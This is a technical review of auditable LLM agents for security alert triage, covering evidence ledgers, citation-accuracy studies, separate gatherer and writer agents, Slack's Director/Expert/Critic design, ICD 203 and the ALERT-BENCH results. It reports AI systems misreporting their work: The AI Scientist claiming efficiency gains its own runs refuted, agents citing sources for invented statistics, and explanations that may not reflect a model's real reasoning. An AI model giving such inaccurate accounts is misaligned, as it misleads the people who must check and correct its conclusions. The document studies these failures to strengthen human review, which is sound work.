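*Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that must quote its evidence. It investigates distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. Lightweight counters monitor the network continuously. When they detect an anomaly, software samples the traffic to identify the likely victim, then extracts statistics and readable fragments from a few representative packets. This short text, called the evidence pack, is the only evidence the model may use.

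The model must answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. The fields include the type of attack, a confidence between 0 and 1, and two to six pieces of evidence, each with a word-for-word quotation from the pack. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, software returns the error to the model for correction. The quotation rule is part of the prompt. A program that searches the pack for each quotation would make this rule a guardrail.

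In a 15-minute replay of recorded and simulated attacks, Holmes correctly identified the attack type in 6 of the 10 incidents that Chen and colleagues list. Three of the four wrong answers were fairly close, such as labelling an attack "other reflection" without naming the service the attackers had abused. The confidence scores did not help identify the errors, since they averaged 0.92 for the wrong answers and 0.87 for the right ones.

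In one of these errors, Holmes classified an attack as a SYN flood, which consists of requests to open new connections, with 0.95 confidence. However, the pack showed that about 98% of the packets carried only an acknowledgement. The main benefit of the design is that an analyst can see this mistake from the stored statistics without repeating the investigation.

The experiment doesn't show that requiring quotations makes the answers more accurate, because it had no comparison version without that requirement. All ten incidents were attacks, so it also couldn't measure false alarms. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

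### The case for claim-level auditability

Rasheed and colleagues argue that research agents have made reports easy to write but not to verify. They call an agent auditable only if an independent reader can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reader may use the report, the cited sources and a structured record of how they connect, but shouldn't have to repeat the work or reconstruct it from logs.

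The main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet its paper claimed improved efficiency because accuracy had risen. The logs contained every run, but the independent evaluators needed hours to find the contradiction because nothing connected the claim to the measurements that refuted it.

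To make such connections explicit, Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts". They then define four measures. Let $C$ be the set of claims, $\pi(c)$ the path from claim $c$ back to its sources, and $P$ the set of pairs in which a claim cites a source. Let $v(c,s)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly source $s$ supports claim $c$, and $\tau$ the lowest acceptable score. The first two measures are

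$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{c \in C : \pi(c) \text{ is complete}\}|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \frac{|\{(c,s) \in P : v(c,s) > \tau\}|}{|P|}$$

Coverage measures how many claims have a complete path to a source, and soundness measures how many citations support their claims. Contradiction transparency measures what share of the conflicts between retrieved sources the report discloses. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

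Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never searches for contrary evidence has no conflicts to disclose. The measure works only alongside a separate check that the search was complete.

Some developers object that ordinary logs are enough, or that continuous checks would make agents slow and expensive. Rasheed and colleagues reply that logs record what an agent did but not which evidence supports which claim, and that finding errors later costs more than checking continuously. They say automated graph checks take only milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for following a link, but judging whether a passage supports a claim takes a model call or a person's time. The paper is a proposal with an invented example of three claims and four sources, and doesn't test whether the graph saves analysts any work.

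### Measuring a report with twenty claims

A simpler version of these measures works with an ordinary ledger. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, 16 of them cite one record each, and a reviewer finds that 12 of those records support their claims.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: claims with a citation | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Citation precision: citations that support their claims | 12 ÷ 16 | 75% |
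| Supported claims: claims that their citations support | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |

With one citation per claim, the share of supported claims is the product of the other two measures, $0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$. Reporting only one of the three can mislead. If the agent deletes the four bad citations but keeps their claims, citation precision rises to 100% while the share of supported claims stays at 60%. If it deletes all eight unsupported claims, every measure reaches 100%, but the report may lose important information. The benchmark that Yu and colleagues use therefore reports the number of supported citations per task as well as the percentage.

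The averages also weight all claims equally. Nineteen well-supported claims about the employee's working hours don't make up for one unsupported claim that nobody stole her password. A security team should require support for every claim the verdict depends on, whatever the average.

### Citation accuracy in deep-research systems

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited public research products in August 2025 with 303 questions. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid, $A_{ij} = 1$ if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the support grid, $B_{ij} = 1$ if source $j$ actually supports statement $i$. Then

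$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}}$$

Accuracy is citation precision. Thoroughness is the share of all available supporting links that the answer cites. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are right, and ten supporting links were available, so its accuracy is 57% (4/7) and its thoroughness is 40% (4/10).

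| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

Accurate citations are not enough if many claims have no supporting source. Most of YouChat's citations were correct, and it cited most of the available support, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed.

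These numbers are rough. A model judged the support, and its judgements correlated only moderately (0.62) with people's. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its table. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. For both to be true, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

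*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 14 newer models. For the commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages. But only 39% to 77% of citations passed a check of whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. A reader who opens a few links and sees pages on the right subject could easily trust the report too much.

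Citation accuracy also fell as the agents searched more. With a limit of 2 tool calls, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations passed the fact check, compared with 45.9% at 10 calls and 16.7% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 80.0%, 74.4% and 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but part of it may come from their method, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

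Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open systems on 20 research tasks and found that citations supported 58.7% of AI-Q's claims, 28.5% of MS-Agent's and 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model that often attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still received overall quality scores competitive with MS-Agent's. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another model's notes instead of the original sources. Software could catch those errors by checking each identifier against the ledger.

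All these studies used web research questions. Citations of log records may be easier to check because the records are short and structured, but none of the studies measured this.

### What the ledger can't show

The ledger shows what evidence the agent had, but not why the model reached its conclusion. A model can reach an answer for one reason and then write a sensible explanation that gives another, and readers can't detect this from the explanation alone. Rasheed and colleagues want to store reasoning steps in their graph, with labels such as "deduction". Readers can evaluate such a step as an argument, but the label doesn't prove that the model used that step to reach its answer.

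Citations have the same limitation. To prepare training examples for QUEST, Xie and colleagues had a small model insert citations into reports that another model had already written. A citation added this way may be correct, but it doesn't show where the sentence came from.

What led the agent to make a claim matters little when the team is deciding whether to accept that claim, since E4 supports the statement that a hosting company owns the address whatever made the model write it. It matters more when the team wants to predict how the agent will behave next time. Suppose the agent dismisses the case and cites E3, but was influenced by the line in the mail about an approved exercise. The team could run the case several times with and without that line. If the verdict changes consistently, the line affected it, even if the agent's explanation never mentions the mail. A single repeat isn't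 enough because the model may make different choices on the same evidence.

### The cost of keeping the evidence

Storing the ledger costs little. If each alert produces fifteen results of 4,000 tokens, or roughly 240 kilobytes of text, a team that handles 100 alerts a day would need about 9 gigabytes a year. The risk of keeping a second copy of sensitive material is a bigger concern. The ledger collects sign-in times, browsing history and mailbox settings from systems that may each have had stricter access rules, and an intruder who reads it also learns what the investigators know.

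The team can reduce this risk by storing only the relevant passage, with enough surrounding text to interpret it. Holmes does something similar by putting short extracts in its evidence pack. Alternatively, the team can store only the query and the checksum and leave the original in the log system. This keeps the ledger small, but nobody can check the claim once the log system deletes the entry. The entry for a dismissed alert could be gone by the time a later incident gives the team a reason to look again.

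An append-only ledger also makes it harder to delete personal data when the retention period ends. One solution is to encrypt each case's stored passages with a separate key and destroy the key then. The passages become unreadable, but the identifiers, outcomes and checksums remain. The software must encrypt queries too, because they contain account names.

Ordinary checksums can still reveal short values. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so if the rest of the record is easy to guess, a computer can calculate the checksum for each possible address and find the one that matches. A checksum that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the key isn't stored in the ledger.

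## Separating the search from the conclusion

Once a ledger holds the evidence, one part of the system, the gatherer, can search, and another, the writer, can draw the conclusion. The gatherer has query tools and an output form with no field for a verdict, so it can only add evidence to the ledger. The writer can read the ledger but has no other access, so it has to draw its conclusion from the evidence already there. Both can run on the same model because software enforces these limits.

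Some web research systems already don't give search tools to the agent that writes the report. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that browses the web, takes notes and stores the original pages, and another that writes the report with those files as its only source of facts. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* describes a similar setup in AI-Q, one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested. AI-Q's research agents return findings, sources and known gaps, and the writing agent can't search for more.

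If AI-Q's writer produces no report, the software can accept one from the orchestrator, the component that assigned the searches, as long as the text has a heading and at least 400 characters. In security work, the run should count as failed instead, because this fallback lets the component that directed the search also draw the conclusion.

### What the separation prevents

An agent that both searches and concludes can use its budget to support an early guess, for example that a frequent traveller made the sign-in herself. Each query about her earlier trips is reasonable on its own, and each result makes the guess seem more likely.

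When the work is divided between a gatherer and a writer, the gatherer has to go through the sub-questions in the alert template, whichever explanation its model rates as most likely. The writer starts with a new context that contains the records but not the gatherer's reasoning, so it doesn't see the gatherer's guess. The selection of records can still be biased. If the gatherer used ten of its fifteen calls on travel history, most of the ledger will be about travel. But the sub-question about the session will still be open, so the software won't accept "dismiss".

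The separation also helps, though less directly, with facts that a model adds from memory. The evidence is fixed before the writing starts, so the checks can compare every claim with a known set of records. However, taking away the search tools doesn't remove what the model learnt in training, and a model writing the report may be more likely to invent a missing fact if it can't look it up.

Those checks are still necessary. In FS-Researcher, the writer could use only the stored files, yet citation accuracy was 60.0% with GPT-5 and 78.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lower accuracy to its tendency to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, making it unclear which source supports which statement.

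### What it costs

The writer has to read the whole ledger. In the earlier token example, the prompt and all fifteen results come to 63,000 input tokens. An agent that resends its full history would have read the same amount in its last run, so using a separate writer doesn't increase the total. An agent that keeps only summaries of older results would have read 14,000 tokens in that run. Giving the originals to a separate writer instead raises the total for the case by about 31%, from 160,500 to 209,500 tokens, but it lets the writer use log lines that the summaries left out.

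Handing evidence to a separate writer can also lose information. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a system in which the agent that researches a section also writes it, so it doesn't have to compress its evidence into a summary for another agent. The potential loss is a good reason to avoid a writer that sees only summaries, but it matters less in alert triage, where the writer can read all fifteen results, than in a long investigation with thousands of records. The report also acknowledges that early findings can anchor the developing account and steer later searches, which is the main problem that a separate writer addresses.

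### Slack's investigation team

At the end of May 2025, an investigation service at Slack was little more than a 300-word prompt. The prompt told the model to act as a security analyst, listed the data sources, set out the steps of an investigation, and described the report's format and the possible classifications. Sometimes the model compared evidence from several sources and produced an excellent report. At other times it quickly settled on a convenient or false explanation without checking its methods.

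Rewording the prompt helped only a little, so Slack's engineers split the work into a chain of model calls. Each call has one task and returns its answer in fixed fields. The original prompt had told the model to question its evidence, with mixed results. When the engineers moved this step into a separate call, the model's behaviour became much more predictable. However, a call can fail if the format is too complicated, and a model can still put an invented fact in the right field.

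The service has three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Asks the questions, decides when to move on, and writes the final report | Most expensive |
| Experts | Query their own data sources and report findings with citations | Cheapest |
| Critic | Checks and scores the findings, then builds a timeline | Medium |

The four Experts cover access, cloud infrastructure, source code and configuration, and threat intelligence. They read the most data, so Slack runs them on the cheapest model.

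An investigation begins with a discovery phase. The Director sends a question to all four Experts so that they examine every data source. After each round, it decides whether to stay in this phase or move on. In the trace phase, it questions one Expert at a time, choosing those whose sources have proved relevant. When it has enough information, it moves to the concluding phase and writes the report.

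An investigation can take hundreds of model calls and produce megabytes of text. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, a post of April 2026, explains that the software passes no message history from one agent call to the next. The agents rely on three documents instead:

- The journal contains the Director's notes. Each one is a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis, and the software adds the phase, round and time. Every agent reads the journal.
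- The review contains the Critic's comments on the latest findings and a score for each. The Critic can look up the exact request behind a citation, the result, and the tool's documentation, so it can notice that an Expert searched the wrong field.
- The timeline puts the credible findings in order. The Critic builds it from the latest review, the previous timeline and the journal. It removes duplicates, prefers the better evidence when times conflict, and lists up to three serious gaps.

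One of Slack's examples shows the benefit of a separate Critic. An alert flagged a sequence of commands that turned out to be legitimate. While checking an Expert's work, the Critic noticed that an earlier process had exposed a credential on its command line, although the Expert had judged the handling of credentials to be secure. The Director then redirected the investigation, and its report recommended escalation. Slack chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the Critic catches such mistakes.

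Slack's design only partly separates the search from the conclusion. The Experts query the data, but the Director steers them and writes the report, so its early guesses can still shape the search. The journal can also spread those guesses. In a sample investigation of a kernel alert, the Director recorded a preliminary assessment of "false positive" and noted less than six minutes later that all four Experts agreed.

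The assessment was correct, because a developer had only installed a package. But the Experts could read the Director's view before they answered, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. Slack's engineers recognise that sharing too much information encourages confirmation bias. One remedy would be to leave hypotheses and preliminary assessments out of the journal that the Experts read.

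### What the Critic's scores mean

Slack published the Critic's scores for 170,000 findings:

| Label | Score | Criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.9–1.0 | Several sources and no contrary signs | 37.7% |
| Highly plausible | 0.7–0.89 | One corroborating source | 25.4% |
| Plausible | 0.5–0.69 | Mixed support | 11.1% |
| Speculative | 0.3–0.49 | Poor support | 10.4% |
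| Misguided | 0.0–0.29 | No evidence, or a misreading of it | 15.4% |

The Critic placed 25.8% of the findings below "plausible". This is one model's assessment of other models' work, and Slack reports no ground truth, such as analysts' own verdicts on a sample. The share of findings that really were bad could therefore be quite different. If $x$ is that share, $s$ the proportion of bad findings that the Critic rejects, and $f$ the proportion of good findings that it wrongly rejects, then

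$$0.258 = s\,x + f\,(1 - x)$$

A Critic that rejects 80% of bad findings and 10% of good ones would produce this result if 23% of the findings were bad. A more lenient Critic that rejects 50% of bad findings and 2% of good ones would produce the same result if 50% were bad.

Slack's engineers acknowledge that a model's review could give false assurance. They use a stronger model for the Critic than for the Experts and tell the Critic to judge only the findings it receives. They also expect the timeline to remove invented findings, because an invented finding would have to fit the rest of the evidence better than the competing real observations.

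A rule that favours a coherent story may work for random errors, but intruders try to make their activity look like ordinary work. The only record of an intruder may be the one that doesn't fit, and the rule could remove it. The writer should therefore receive a list of the findings left out of the timeline.

### Three ways to order searching and writing

Research systems that write long reports differ in when they stop searching:

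| Method | Order of work | Searching during the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-write | Collect all the evidence, then write | No |
| Plan-then-write | Search and build an outline, then write from it | No |
| Interleaved drafting | Draft, find weak parts, search again and extend the draft | Yes |

Yu and colleagues express the simplest form of retrieve-then-write as $r = f(q, D)$. This method is easy to control, but the report can lack structure when the evidence pool is large.

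*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) adds an outline. A planner searches the web, and another model selects promising pages, summarises them for the planner, and stores quotations and figures in a memory bank. The planner then expands or reorganises the outline and links each part to stored evidence. It repeats these steps until it judges the outline complete.

WebWeaver's writer can only retrieve stored evidence, write, or stop. It works on one section at a time and loads only the evidence that the outline cites for that section. After each section, the system replaces that evidence in the writer's context with a short placeholder. This prevents material for one section from distorting another, which matters because the planner often reads more than 100 pages.

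The planner's outline can contain much of the conclusion, so the planner is not strictly a gatherer. For example, the heading "How the attacker stole the password" presupposes an attacker. In alert triage, neutral sub-questions from the template can replace the planner's outline.

*AgentCPM-Report* (AgentCPM Team, February 2026) alternates between planning and writing instead of fixing the full plan first. Its agent begins with a short outline of top-level headings. For each section, it writes a search query that takes the existing draft into account, reads the results and writes the text. It then rereads the whole draft and either stops or divides one weak section into subsections, which it researches and writes in the same way. The agent can divide sections up to 12 times.

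### Whether a separate writer makes reports shallow

AgentCPM argues that people often discover gaps, contradictions and new ideas while writing. A system that fixes its outline beforehand assumes it already has all the important information, so its writer can only carry out the plan. The report may be well organised but shallow, a limit the paper calls an "insight ceiling".

They tested this on DeepResearch Bench with the same model, Qwen3-235B, in both designs. In this benchmark, a judging model scores each report against a reference report. As *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* explains, the result is

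$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

so 50 means that the report is as good as the reference. Interleaved drafting scored 50.72 and plan-then-write 49.90. The difference was larger for insight, at 1.19 points, and for comprehensiveness, at 0.98 points.

The team also trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to use the interleaved method. It scored 50.11 overall, close to the 50.58 of WebWeaver running on Claude Sonnet 4. Its insight score was higher, at 52.64 against 50.02, but its readability was much lower, at 44.17 against 49.79. This comparison mixes the effects of model, training and method, so the test with one model, which supports a small gain in depth, is better evidence for the developers' argument.

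An experiment with FS-Researcher suggests the opposite. When Zhu and colleagues merged its gatherer and writer into one agent, the score fell from 52.76 to 42.41, and the score for insight fell by 16.89 points. They suggest that the merged agent started writing before it had enough evidence and had too little room in its context for both jobs.

The size of this drop is doubtful. The merged agent had only three rounds to search and write, while the original writer had no limit after three rounds of gathering. The merged agent also had to produce a finished report in each round, whereas AgentCPM-Report drafts gradually. Zhu and colleagues describe these experiments as using ten sampled questions, yet 52.76 is the full system's score in the main results on all 100. The two experiments show that a badly organised single agent does poorly and a well-organised one can do slightly better than a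 fixed plan.

Neither experiment measured whether the conclusions were true. A new connection between two facts may be valuable in a market report even if it is speculative, but in alert triage, a connection that first appears while the model is writing could be a familiar attack story from its training. Triage questions are also known in advance, so there is less to discover during drafting. The AgentCPM argument is stronger for an incident investigation, where one compromised account can lead to questions about machines that nobody had considered.

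### Asking for evidence without searching

A writer without search tools can still send the gatherer a request to search for missing evidence. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a similar loop before the writing begins. A verifier checks each package of findings for support and coverage and returns any that fail to the researcher, which can search again. In Slack's system, the Director can use the Critic's list of gaps to write new questions for the Experts.

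In alert triage, a request could have three fields: the sub-question, the missing fact, and a result that would count against the writer's current view. The writer in the sign-in case could ask for "changes to mailbox rules in the session that began at 09:14". It shouldn't ask for "proof that the attacker forwarded mail", because the gatherer would then know what it was expected to find. The third field makes the writer less likely to ask only for evidence that confirms its view.

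The software should check each request against the run's permissions and count the resulting calls towards the limit of fifteen. Without a limit, the writer could direct the whole search one request at a time, and the separation would no longer protect against an early guess. These requests fit well in the third round of calls, which fills the remaining gaps. The writer also has to reread the ledger after new results arrive, which adds to the cost.

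### Whether stronger models still need the separation

A developer could object that such structure compensates for weak models and will become unnecessary as models improve. Some evidence supports this. Choubey and colleagues' research system helped GPT-4.1 a great deal but helped the stronger GPT-5.1 only slightly.

Other results show larger gains from structure. Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.9 on DeepResearch Bench with only a search tool, 49.71 in Google's own research system, and 52.51 in FS-Researcher. In their test on 100 questions from BrowseComp, which has answers that a grader can verify, GPT-5 answered 54.9% correctly in OpenAI's system and 68.0% in FS-Researcher. The systems also differ in how they store notes and how long they search, so these results don't isolate the effect of a separate writer. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may need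 less structure.

LongCat and AgentCPM-Report both remove the boundary between researching and writing, but neither clearly shows that stronger models make structure unnecessary. LongCat removes it to avoid losing evidence in a handover, and still has separate planners, a critic and editors. AgentCPM-Report concludes that process design matters more than model size.

Separating the search from the conclusion also has benefits that don't depend on the quality of the writing and that remain with a stronger model. A writing component without outside tools can't leak data through a search, and a reviewer can see exactly which evidence it received. A team that wants to merge the components to save money could run both versions on old cases and compare which cases each one wrongly dismisses.

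### What the conclusion must state

Intelligence analysts also have to draw conclusions from incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for analysts' reports in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

The directive requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. In the sign-in case, "a hosting company owns the address" is information from a record. "The browsing log captures about half of all submitted forms" is an assumption, because the argument depends on it but no record confirms it. "Somebody else probably signed in" is a judgement based on both. If an important assumption could be wrong, the report should explain how that would change the judgement.

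ICD 203 also gives fixed meanings to words for likelihood:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

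Analysts should take their terms from only one of the two columns. Without such a scale, one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. An agent that puts the chance of a takeover at 60% after reading complete logs has a much better basis for that figure than one that reaches it after half its queries failed. Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers can easily confuse them.

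For alert triage, the conclusion therefore needs a verdict, a likelihood, a confidence level, the main assumptions and the gaps. ICD 203 also requires plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, signs that would change the judgement. Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An agent that returns "undetermined" should still state how likely a takeover is, so an analyst knows which cases to open first.

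The directive was designed for people, and a model can use the directive's vocabulary without judging well. The model in Holmes, the agent for investigating network attacks, gave slightly higher confidence scores to its wrong answers than to its right ones. ICD 203 also doesn't define what evidence justifies low, moderate or high confidence. A security team can set rules for this. For example, software could allow only "low" while any sub-question is open, and "high" only when records from at least two independent systems support the judgement.

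### DeepFaith's reports from structured evidence

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) applies a strict form of this separation to incident reports. Other models detect the attack, estimate which stage it has reached, and choose a response. The language model only turns their output into a short summary, a timeline and a reason for the response.

The system first converts the output into text fields for the stage, the times, the connections between programs and files, and the chosen action. It puts these in a prompt that forbids unsupported claims, and the model writes a report. Software then splits the report into claims and calculates a faithfulness score:

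$$F = \frac{\text{claims that match a fact in the evidence}}{\text{all claims in the report}}$$

If $F$ is below 0.8, the model has to write the report again.

Phan and colleagues tested DeepFaith on simulated attacks in a model company network. All methods that used a language model ran on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023.

| Method | Claims with support | Rate of invented events |
|---|---|---|
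| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% |
| Plain language model | 68% | 21.4% |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 15.8% |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% |

DeepFaith's timelines were also more accurate, with 88% of events matching the times in the evidence, compared with 60% for the plain language model. Without the final check and rewriting, 86% of its claims were supported. This suggests that well-organised evidence and a strict prompt account for much of the improvement, while the check and rewriting add a further 6 points.

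The template's result raises doubts about the measure. The template copies its facts straight from the evidence, and its output rarely included an invented event, yet the software counted 28% of its claims as unsupported. The software may reject some true claims because of their wording, which would affect all four methods.

A threshold of 0.8 is also too low for a security verdict. In the paper's main example, the software accepted a report with a score of 0.83, so about one claim in six had no match in the evidence. The verdict could depend on that claim. Even a perfect score would show only that the report matches the evidence the models supplied. If those models identified the wrong stage of the attack, a faithful report would repeat the mistake.

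DeepFaith also adjusts its wording to what Phan and colleagues call confidence. In the example, this was the 78% probability that the attacker was moving from one machine to another. Under ICD 203, that number is a likelihood; a confidence level would also reflect whether the logs were complete.

### The conclusion in the sign-in case

Suppose the run in the sign-in case reaches its time limit just after the fifth record, E5. The writer receives E1 to E5 and the three sub-questions. It also gets working figures from the alert template, so it doesn't have to invent a probability.

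According to these figures, one in five similar alerts is a takeover, so the odds start at 1 to 4. Hosting companies own the address in 60% of takeovers and 5% of innocent sign-ins. The browsing log captures about half of all submitted forms, so an empty result halves the odds that the employee gave her password to a fake page. If that is the only way an intruder could have got it, the odds of a takeover are

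$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.60}{0.05} \times 0.5 = 1.5$$

or a probability of 60%. E1 doesn't change this much, because the employee would pass the second factor and a fake page could pass her code to an intruder. E5 doesn't change it at all, since the query timed out.

The assumption about the browsing log is critical. If the log captures 90% of forms, the last factor is 0.1 instead of 0.5 and the probability is only 23%. The draft has to show this:

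| Part | Draft conclusion |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Undetermined. Takeover suspected. |
| Likelihood | Somebody other than the employee likely signed in at 09:14. |
| Confidence | Low. The judgement depends mainly on who owns the address (E4), and one of the main queries failed (E5). |
| Information | The employee's laptop opened the link at 09:02 (E2). The 09:14 sign-in passed the second factor (E1). A hosting company owns its address (E4). The laptop's log contains no submitted form (E3). |
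| Assumption | The log captures about half of all submitted forms. If it captures 90%, a takeover is unlikely. |
| Alternative | The employee signed in herself through a service that hides her location. |
| Gaps | The account's activity after 09:14 is unknown (E5). Nobody has examined the page behind the link or checked whether the company knows the device. |
| What would change the judgement | A device that belongs to the employee would make a takeover less likely. A new rule that forwards her mail outside the company would justify "escalate". |

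Under the stopping rule, the verdict is "undetermined". None of the five records is strong enough evidence of an intruder for the software to accept "escalate", and the open sub-questions rule out "dismiss". The case still goes to an analyst, and the likelihood of an intruder puts it ahead of undetermined alerts that are probably harmless. The analyst can start by repeating the query that timed out.

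## Reviewing the conclusion before it is accepted

The draft conclusion in the sign-in case is "undetermined", partly because the query behind E5 timed out. Before the case leaves the system, a reviewer, either a person or a separate model call, can check the draft against the ledger. Having the agent check its own work would use fewer resources, but Tsegai and colleagues found that this often makes the verdict worse. Their study compares several ways of organising and reviewing an investigation on the same alerts.

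### Five designs on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH from a public collection of logs. They replayed four days of these logs through a working SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts on both attacks and ordinary activity. Their sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agent starts with only a single alert. It can search for related alerts, follow an address or user name, count events and look for unusual patterns. It must then either escalate or dismiss the alert.

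The five designs all used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and the same search tools.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Maximum tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 7 |
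| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 |

The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of escalated alerts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the agent escalates). If $TP$ is the number of attacks escalated, $FP$ the number of harmless alerts escalated and $FN$ the number of attacks dismissed, then

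$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, scored highest, with 0.744 out of a perfect 1, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attacks (40.4%). Self-Consistency dismissed 54.2%. Chain-of-Verification dismissed 70.2% and used more than six times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt.

Only 26 attacks escaped all five designs. A team could therefore run all five and escalate whatever any of them flags. That would catch 199 attacks but also send analysts 143 harmless alerts.

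### Why the agents dismissed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues looked for causes in the records of all 6,235 investigations. The first cause they found was that agents treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it dismissed 98.6% of attacks, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

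Across the five designs, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals, close to their 18.0% share of the whole sample. Finding nothing had barely changed the odds of an attack, but the agents closed the alerts anyway. Some of these attacks may simply have been harder to investigate, so the comparison doesn't prove that the empty results caused every error.

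More searching didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attacks where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they performed similarly: ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated 85. ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records.

The second cause was that the model reviewed its verdict in the same context, rereading the whole investigation, including the reasoning that led to that verdict.

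| Design | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 cases where it changed its verdict, it had retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the same evidence. Chain-of-Verification made the more dangerous error of missing attacks, as its review cut the number it caught from 121 to 67.

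The third cause was that the agents put no more effort into dismissals than into escalations. In every design, the average number of tool calls before a dismissal and before an escalation differed by at most 25%. In four of the five designs, the agents found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address these causes. It divides the work among three model roles and one ordinary program:

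1. The Strategist, a model, reads the alert and requests evidence, with up to five requests per round.
2. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs each request. It adds the outcome to an append-only ledger and labels it as records found, nothing found or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with the ledger entries that support it and a confidence between 0 and 1. If it has used all five requests, the software makes it commit on the evidence it has.
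4. The Adversary, a separate model call, compares the thesis with the ledger. It can object that a record contradicts the thesis or that a specific piece of evidence is missing, and it can also agree. It has no search tools and can't see the Strategist's reasoning.
5. The Judge reads the thesis, the challenge and the evidence. It either gives a verdict or names the missing evidence and starts another round. In the third round it must decide.

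The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Under its instructions, failing to find related threats is not enough by itself to dismiss an alert.

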